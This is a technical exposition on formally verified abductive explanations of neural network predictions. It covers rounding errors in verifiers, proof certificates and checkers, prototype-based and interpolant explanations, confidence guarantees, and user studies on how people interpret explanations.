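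computed lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the instance, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. Both are needed because L describes only the real-valued network. The argument goes from the computed lead at the instance to the real lead there, then to the real lead at the other input, and then to the computed lead at that input. The theorem also requires checking that no number becomes too large for the format.

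The error limits come from a standard result about sums of products. If a neuron adds n products, rounding has the same effect as a relative change of at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 in each weight, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. This holds whatever order the software adds the products in. In the 32-bit format, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit for a neuron with 784 inputs is about 0.005%. In a 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit rises to 47%. Murray found that the accumulated limits in the 16-bit format were too large to certify anything useful.

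Murray also looked for failures in an existing certifier whose proofs assume real-number arithmetic, using three 32-bit image classifiers. Some of its guarantees were false, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the distances people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search through ordinary images found no failures for the certified test images. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for networks trained in the usual way.

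A small change to the formula can give an explanation the same protection. The solver searches for an input with o₁ ≤ o₂ + δ instead of o₁ ≤ o₂, where δ is larger than any rounding error in the lead. With δ = 0.000001, x₁ = 1 is still sufficient in the example network, and the solver rejects the near-tie in the table even with all three features fixed. The change may make some explanations longer and leave some instances with no guaranteed explanation.

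### Following the program's own order

Verifiers often compute in floating point, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that their intervals contain the real-valued result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that these intervals can still exclude what a deployed network computes.

The sum from the start of this section shows why. Suppose a verifier computes an interval for the sum in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. No step needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1. A program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier follows the program's order, it encloses 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final interval runs from 0 to 2, which includes both answers.

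The paper proves that interval methods are sound for the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and known, and the verifier follows that order with the same number format and rounding rules. If the program may use any order, some choices of order and input produce an interval that misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find the worst case, and the paper conjectures that finding it is NP-hard. Every verifier tested in the paper could be misled about the behaviour of a deployed network.

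Murray's limits cover all orders at once, so there is no need to search for the worst one, but this also makes them looser. They still hold only if the hardware follows the standard rounding rules.

Another solution is to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/1024. Adding them is exact as long as the result stays in range, so the order of addition doesn't matter, and only operations such as multiplication need rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a way to keep rounding errors within known limits and make verification sound in practice. However, converting a trained network to fixed point changes its weights, so the proofs must be about the converted network.

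### Checking the solver's answer

We can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but we can't check a solver's report that none exists this way. Isac, Barrett and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) that verifiers are as prone to errors as other programs, and that their long floating-point calculations can produce false answers. The remedy is to make the solver output a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

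For linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma provides such a certificate. It states that a list of inequalities has no solution exactly when we can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The multipliers are the certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three checks: no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel in the sum, and the right-hand side of the sum is negative. These checks take only multiplication and addition, even if finding the multipliers takes a sophisticated solver.

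A network also contains ReLUs, so the certificate has to be a tree. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf, where a branch ends, has its own multipliers. To certify that x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1 in the example network, we need to split only the second ReLU:

- If it is inactive, h₂ is 0, so o₂ is 0.5.
- If it is active, h₂ is x₃ − 1. This is at most 0 because x₃ is at most 1, so o₂ is at most 0.5.

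In both cases, h₁ is at least x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so o₁ is at least 1. A counterexample would need o₁ ≤ o₂, which gives 1 ≤ o₁ ≤ o₂ ≤ 0.5. These are the multipliers that produce the contradiction:

| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier if inactive | Multiplier if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ ≤ −1 | the fact x₁ = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | feature space | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ ≤ 1 | feature space | 0 | 1 |
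| x₁ + x₂ − h₁ ≤ 0.5 | first ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ ≤ 0 | second ReLU, inactive | 1 | not available |
| x₁ − x₃ + h₂ ≤ 0 | second ReLU, active | not available | 1 |
| 2h₁ − o₁ ≤ 0 | score of class 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o₂ − h₂ ≤ 0.5 | score of class 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o₁ − o₂ ≤ 0 | negated class | 1 | 1 |

In each of the two columns, every variable cancels and the right-hand sides add up to −0.5. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities match the original question and that the two cases cover everything the ReLU can do.

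A certificate for a larger network may need exponentially many leaves. If every true "no counterexample" answer had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, and whether it does is a major open problem.

Certifying a whole explanation takes only one certificate, even though the deletion algorithm may call the solver hundreds of times, because only the final set has to be sufficient. The counterexamples showing that no fact is redundant need no certificate, although a near-tie may need exact arithmetic.

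### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, the verifier that several of the explanation methods use. Marabou handles the linear part of a problem by adding multiples of equations together, so it only has to record the multiples that lead to a contradiction. It also tightens the bounds on variables as it searches. For each variable, it keeps one list of multipliers for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, because storing a separate proof of every new bound would take too much memory. Some bounds follow from a ReLU rather than from the equations, and the proof records those as separate lemmas.

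They tested this on 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, checking four properties of each. Marabou reported no counterexample for 113 of the 180 questions, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 questions. An SMT solver, cvc5, then showed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none of the 77 had a solution, so Marabou's answers were right despite the faulty certificates. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

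The first checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so users had to trust it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers. They proved in Imandra that a certificate the checker accepts at a leaf rules out a solution. They also proved that a ReLU's two cases cover all possibilities, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left a proof about the complete checker to future work.

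Exactness made the checker very slow. On 90 questions about a small robot navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, while the old one took 0.05 seconds. Marabou needed about 0.92 seconds to solve the questions and produce the proofs. The new checker's developers think much of the gap comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster exact checker seems possible.

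Large proofs are also a problem for memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing lemmas that the final contradictions don't need. The method works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that the contradiction uses, directly or through other lemmas. It also removes a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. In the active case above, for example, the right-hand sides add up to −0.5, so a looser bound of x₃ ≤ 1.4 would still give −0.1. If Marabou had started with x₃ ≤ 1.4 and later derived x₃ ≤ 1 as a lemma, the proof could leave that lemma out.

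The table shows averages before and after minimisation with the version that accounts for dependencies between lemmas across the proof. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Seconds to check | Seconds to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | 266 → 288 |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | 1,278 → 1,406 |
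| Text classification | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | 14.7 → 15.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.59 |

Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 collision avoidance questions. Removing unused lemmas was enough to eliminate these failures, although Marabou then ran out of time on 29 questions. It proved that no counterexample exists for 107 questions, up from 82.

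Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and the 2022 proofs don't cover that step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing proof-producing tools also don't support abstraction, which makes larger networks manageable by replacing them with smaller ones. It proposes proving separately that the property holds for the smaller network and that the smaller network over-approximates the original. For now, users of the fastest explanation methods usually have to trust the verifier.

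*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of fractions, which a checker can verify in exact arithmetic regardless of which solver produced them. But even a perfect certificate proves only that the guarantee follows from the formula. If the formula contains a wrong bound, as in the earlier example where it wrongly limited h₂ to at most 0.4, the certificate for a false guarantee passes every check.

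### The full chain of assumptions

Software also has to convert the trained network into a form that the verifier accepts, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the converted network can differ from the original. An export tool that records the operations of one run may miss a branch that the network takes on other inputs. Software may also pad the edges of an image differently, swap the axes of a table of numbers or leave the network in training mode. These mistakes often produce no error message.

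TorchLean tries to close this gap by using a single definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, both to run the network and to reason about it. Its proofs don't cover code for graphics cards. Other researchers verify a version of the network written in the programming language C, because the usual formats for exchanging networks leave out implementation details.

For an explanation to hold in a running system, all of the following must be true:

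| Assumption | How it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The formula contains the deployed weights | Someone retrains the network or shortens its weights after the proof | Build the formula from the deployed file and repeat the proof after every change |
| The encoding allows everything the network can compute | The export drops or alters an operation | Prove coverage, and compare the outputs on test inputs |
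| The bounds hold over the whole feature space | They come from training data or from careless rounding | Compute them from the feature limits and round outwards |
| The solver is right that there is no counterexample | It has a bug or a rounding error | Check a certificate with a separate program |
| Rounding in the program cannot change the class | Two scores nearly tie | Require a lead larger than the rounding error |
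| The features mean the same in the formula and in the program | The two use different preprocessing | Use the same preprocessing code for both, and reject inputs outside the feature space |

Preprocessing is easy to forget because it happens before the network starts, but a change in it can make a proven rule false. Suppose x₁ is a patient's age, and the training software divided it by 80, the highest age in the data. The proof that x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1 then becomes the rule IF age = 80 THEN class 1. If a hospital's software divides by 100 instead, an 80-year-old enters the network as x₁ = 0.8. With x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the scores are 0.6 and 0.7, and the network predicts class 2. The rule that the doctor reads is then false, even if the weights, the encoding, the bounds, the certificate and the arithmetic are all correct.

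## Does a sufficient set of inputs explain a decision to a person?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, copper expands when heated, and someone heated this copper rod, so the rod expanded. On their account, the premises explain the expansion because they are true, they entail it, and the deduction needs the law.

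An abductive explanation has the same form as a deductive explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's account. The formula F takes the place of the law, the listed feature values are the conditions, and the predicted class is the event. Ignatiev and colleagues took their definition from work on abduction, not from Hempel and Oppenheim, but the comparison is useful because some of the famous counterexamples to the deductive account also raise problems for explanations of networks.

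### Salt, pills and flagpoles

Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt and drops it in water. All salt under this spell dissolves in water, so that law and the spell together entail that this salt dissolves, but the spell doesn't make it dissolve. Minimality rules out this explanation. Being salt is enough for the entailment, so the deletion algorithm would delete the spell.

Another counterexample, from Wesley Salmon, is a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. One of the two facts is again redundant, but minimality doesn't determine which. If the pills always work, being a man and taking the pills are each sufficient alone, so each is an abductive explanation, and the algorithm returns whichever it tests last. Most people would accept only his being a man as the reason, but both explanations are correct for a classifier that predicts "not pregnant"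 for all men and for everyone on the pill.

The flagpole example is harder to rule out. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height and the sun's angle entail the shadow's length, and they seem to explain it. But the shadow's length and the sun's angle also entail the pole's height, and we wouldn't say that a shadow explains why a pole is 10 metres tall. Requiring minimality doesn't exclude this deduction, because it needs both premises.

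A network mostly avoids the problem because its software computes the scores from the inputs, and C contains only inputs. The problem can return if someone adds background knowledge that links the features, because a feature that the classifier ignores may then be sufficient, as in Cooper and Amgoud's examples. It also returns when a reader mistakes an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the world. If a network estimates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow explains the estimate but not the height.

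Unlike the law about copper, which anyone can understand, F is unreadable for a sizeable network, and an abductive explanation leaves it out. Two networks that classify every input identically have the same abductive explanations, however differently they compute the class. A person therefore learns from the explanation which inputs suffice for the class, but not how the network computes the class from them.

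### Which explanation should a person see?

A prediction may have a huge number of abductive explanations, so Ignatiev and colleagues suggest having a program list several of them or letting the user state a preference.

We can express a preference among explanations by giving each feature a penalty and looking for the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty. If all features have the same penalty, the best explanation of (1, 1, 0) in the example network is {x₁ = 1}. If x₁ has a penalty of 3, perhaps because it is a laboratory result that the patient can't interpret, and the other features have a penalty of 1 each, the best explanation is {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0}, with a total penalty of 2. The hitting set algorithm can find it by choosing the hitting set with the lowest total penalty at each step instead of the smallest one.

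The order of deletion is a rougher way to express a preference. On images of digits, Ignatiev and colleagues also tried deleting the dark pixels first, so that the explanation would keep the light strokes where possible. The explanation of a 1 still did not follow the digit's outline. The strokes of a 1 often fit inside those of a 3, so some pixels outside the 1 have to stay to rule out a 3.

Neither remedy is complete. A list can be too long to read, as with the German credit data, where each prediction has about 59 explanations. And whoever sets the preference can use it to hide a feature's role. If a bank always tests first whether the applicant's sex can be dropped, sex will be missing from the explanation whenever the other features suffice, even if sex alone would have guaranteed the rejection. An auditor should therefore check whether sex appears in any explanation, not just the bank's.

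### Prototypes in place of pixels

Deleting inputs in a better order doesn't help much with images, where explanations often contain hundreds of pixels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that the pixel is the wrong unit for a human reader. Their explanations still entail the prediction, but they use larger visual parts instead of pixels.

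Their method needs a prototype network, such as ProtoPNet from 2019. The network divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its latent representation. It compares these representations with prototypes, which are representations of training image patches that are typical of some class. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the new image. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations.

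Soria and colleagues illustrate this with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The prototypes' names are only there to help the reader, since training does not produce names.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
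| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor class scores 47 and the royal class 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations. If it shows only one, the explanation is "royal beak, 8", which implies that no other activation is above 8. If another image has activations of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch, with the rest unchanged, the explanation still applies. But the emperor class now scores 137 and the royal class 115, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

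Adding the next prototype, "yellow neck patch, 3", is enough to guarantee the prediction, because every remaining activation must now lie between 0 and 3. Even in the worst case for the royal class, with the emperor beak and the black back at 3 and the crests at 0, royal scores 95 and the other class scores 81. A reader might find it odd that the explanation now contains a feature that counts against the prediction, but it is included because its modest activation limits the support for the other class.

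The last layer is linear, so a program can find the worst case by simple arithmetic, without a solver. Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of activation until the prediction is guaranteed. Another of their methods uses geometry to limit many similarities from a few known distances. For example, if two prototypes are 5 units apart and a patch is 1 unit from one of them, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the other.

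The table shows how many prototypes the simpler method needed on average. Training started with ten prototypes per class.

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
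| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's explanations, which they assume show ten prototypes, are misleading. These averages don't quite support that conclusion, especially for cars, where correct predictions needed only about 12 prototypes on average. But the averages for birds and flowers leave little doubt that ten is usually far too few. The geometric method gave shorter explanations for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but for birds it needed more than 10,000 pairs of patches and prototypes.

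They admit that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable by humans, and treat this as a finding about prototype networks, which researchers often describe as interpretable by design. The rule is also hard for a person to apply to a new photograph without the network, because only the network can compute whether the photograph's royal beak has a similarity of 8.

The design of the network makes a large difference. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several other prototype networks. One of these, PIP-Net, has no negative weights in its last layer, and its training pushes most weights to zero. The activations of the prototypes with a positive weight for the predicted class determine that class's exact score. No activation can exceed 1, so the program can also compute the maximum possible score for every rival class. It then adds to the explanation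 the activations that most reduce the highest of these maximums, until no rival can win.

On pets, this method needed an average of 30 prototypes for PIP-Net, while the simpler method needed 99 for ProtoPNet. On birds, the simpler method needed 18 for PIP-Net and 314 for ProtoPNet, though the number varied widely between images. PIP-Net's accuracy was about one percentage point lower on both datasets. A person could look through 18 prototypes, though that is still a lot.

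### Regions that relate several features

An abductive explanation is a list of fixed feature values, so it can't express how features work together. A doctor may care about weight relative to height, but the explanation can only fix each of them separately. Craig interpolation produces explanations that relate several features to one another.

If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula I that A entails, that contradicts B, and that contains only variables A and B share. To explain a prediction, let A be the instance C and let B be F ∧ ¬E. These share only the features, so I is a statement about the features. It is true of the instance because C entails it, and it guarantees the predicted class because it contradicts F ∧ ¬E. An algorithm can construct I from a single solver proof that C ∧ F ∧ ¬E is unsatisfiable.

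In the example network, a counterexample to class 1 needs o₁ ≤ o₂, and the second ReLU gives two cases:

- If it is inactive, the counterexample must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.75.
- If it is active, the counterexample must satisfy 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ ≤ 1.5.

At the instance (1, 1, 0), the two sums are 2 and 5, so both conditions fail. One possible interpolant is therefore

x₁ + x₂ > 0.75 and 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ > 1.5.

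This region contains all the inputs that the network puts in class 1, which make up 64% of the feature space, while the abductive explanation x₁ = 1 covers only one face of the cube. Interpolants can also be much narrower. For example, the conditions x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ ≥ 5 form a valid interpolant, but only the instance itself satisfies both. Interpolation algorithms differ in how far they move the limits away from the instance.

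Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, call any formula about the features that guarantees the network's predicted class a space explanation. Abductive explanations, ranges of values and distance-restricted explanations are all special cases. The paper compares explanations of different shapes on a small network with three features, each between 0 and 4. For the instance (1, 1, 3), the abductive explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, which covers a line. Widening these values to 1 to 4 for x₁ and 3 to 4 for x₃ gives a box that fills 19% of the feature space. The condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 covers half of the space, including the whole box.

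#### Using the neurons' activity at the instance

Interpolation needs a proof, and proofs get harder to find as networks get deeper. In their 2026 paper on neuron activations, Kolárik and colleagues therefore run the network on the instance and record which ReLUs are active. The solver can then try each neuron's recorded state first, which speeds up the search without changing the formula's meaning. Alternatively, the encoding can fix the neuron in that state, which removes the case split.

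Fixing a neuron changes the formula, so the explanation must include a condition that keeps the neuron in its recorded state. In the example network at (1, 1, 0), the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. With both fixed, o₁ is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and o₂ is 0.5, so class 1 wins whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0.75. The second ReLU stays inactive only if x₃ ≤ x₁, so the explanation becomes

x₁ + x₂ > 0.75 and x₃ ≤ x₁.

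The first ReLU needs no separate condition because x₁ + x₂ > 0.75 already keeps it active. The new explanation is correct for the original network, but it leaves out inputs such as (0.5, 1, 1), which the network assigns to class 1 with the second ReLU active.

To avoid losing too much, a hybrid version looks for a nearby input with a different class. It fixes the neurons that have the same state for both the instance and that input. It leaves the rest free, since neurons that switch state are likely to matter for the boundary between the classes.

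Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on images and medical data, using networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The plain encoding never finished in time on networks with more than four layers, while the new versions could explain much deeper ones. The hybrid was usually the fastest or second fastest. It was much faster than VeriX on images, but VeriX was slightly faster than all the new versions on heart attack risk data.

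Fixing all the neurons also produced larger regions in practice, which seems to contradict the example above. On the heart attack networks with up to four layers, every region found by only guiding the solver lay inside the corresponding region found by fixing every neuron. This is probably because interpolation algorithms rarely find the largest possible region, but get closer to it when the constraints are simple. This comparison used an algorithm that stays fairly close to the instance. With algorithms that generalise more, one region seldom contained the other.

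The explanations are much harder to read than a list of features. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations remain large and complex, and some of the formulas take up megabytes. They use another program to turn the formula into a picture. For a digit, the program takes a few seconds to find a darker version of the image that is still inside the region the formula describes. The picture shows how far some pixels can change together without affecting the prediction. But it shows only one point in a region with 784 dimensions, so a person who sees it doesn't know what the region looks like in other directions.

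### Guaranteeing the confidence as well as the class

The conclusion of the entailment can change too. An abductive explanation guarantees only the class, so it may cover both inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and inputs that it nearly put in another class. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, worry that users will assume all of these predictions are equally reliable. They describe a flower that a model classifies as *Iris setosa* with 98% confidence. The explanation is its petal length and width, but the same explanation applies to another flower that the model classifies with only 51% confidence.

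The minimum confidence threshold of an explanation is the lowest confidence that the model assigns to any input the explanation covers. To compute it, the solver minimises the score of the predicted class instead of only checking that the class can't change. To get a stronger explanation, the deletion algorithm keeps every feature whose removal would let the confidence fall below a level the user chose. One pass over the features is still enough, because adding features to an explanation never lowers its minimum confidence.

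The same idea applies to the example network. With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on how far one score leads the other. At (1, 1, 0), class 1 leads by 2.5, which gives 92% confidence. The explanation {x₁ = 1} guarantees a lead of only 0.5, or 62% confidence, and so does {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0}. If the user asks for at least 90%, the only abductive explanation is {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1}, which guarantees the full 92%. It includes x₂ = 1 even though x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the class.

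Chagas and colleagues tested this on boosted trees with two classes. The table shows averages for 100 predictions of the positive class in each dataset. The stronger explanations had to guarantee at least half of the instance's raw score, the number the model converts into a confidence.

| Dataset | Confidence for the instance | Guaranteed by ordinary explanation | Features | Guaranteed by stronger explanation | Features |
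|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 77% | 4.4 |
| adult | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 79% | 5.6 |
| mushroom | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 97% | 6.0 |
| spambase | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 83% | 17.5 |

The ordinary explanations often guarantee little more than 50% confidence in the prediction, even when the model is very confident about the instance itself. Stronger guarantees usually require more features. Chagas and colleagues call the increase modest, partly because they measure it against the total number of features in the data. Relative to the length of the explanations themselves, it ranges from about 15% on the adult data to more than 80% on mushrooms. For 1% to 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and the class, they found an explanation of the same length with a stronger guarantee.

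These guarantees concern the model's own confidence, which may be high even when the prediction is wrong.

### What readers take an explanation to mean

A person who reads that x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 explain class 1 might conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, or that lowering x₂ would change the class. Neither is true, because x₁ = 1 guarantees the class by itself. The explanation correctly gives a set of inputs that is sufficient for the class, but it doesn't show whether other inputs matter or which changes would alter the class.

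There seems to be very little direct evidence on how people read proven sufficient sets. The closest evidence comes from the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, whose rules look the same but allow exceptions. In its user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort after seeing anchors than after seeing linear explanations or no explanation. This suggests that the IF–THEN form is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether readers understand what the rule leaves undetermined.

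Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied that problem with other kinds of explanation. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a network that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

- SHAP-style feature scores
- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would produce a chosen score
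- curves that show how the score changes as one feature varies

Xuan and colleagues then asked which features had mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change. No single explanation could answer all four questions. Participants were good at reading what an explanation displayed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they often made up a rule for finding one. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest change were the most important for the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the curves, which don't measure it.

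Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because reading them correctly depends on details they don't show. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. People often stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed.

They then built a chatbot that detects when a question can't be answered from the explanation on screen, tells the user why, and provides another explanation that does answer it. They tested it online with 316 people, who later answered ten questions without its help. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of all ten questions that people answered correctly.

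| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that only states the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Without the chatbot, people who saw feature scores got 67.6% of the answerable questions right. Their overall result implies that they recognised only about 37% of the unanswerable ones. The chatbot users had spent more time on the task and had practised asking about the explanation's limits, so some of them may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. That can't explain the whole effect, because the full chatbot also improved answers to the answerable questions.

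None of these explanations was a sufficient set, so the results apply to abductive explanations only by analogy. But the mistake of treating the features in a counterfactual as the most important ones is much like the mistake of treating every feature outside an abductive explanation as unimportant.

If the analogy holds, an abductive explanation should come with a note about its limits and a second explanation covering what it leaves out. The contrastive explanations are an obvious choice. For (1, 1, 0), the note would warn that features outside {x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0} may still matter. The contrastive explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, would show that the class can't change unless x₁ changes.
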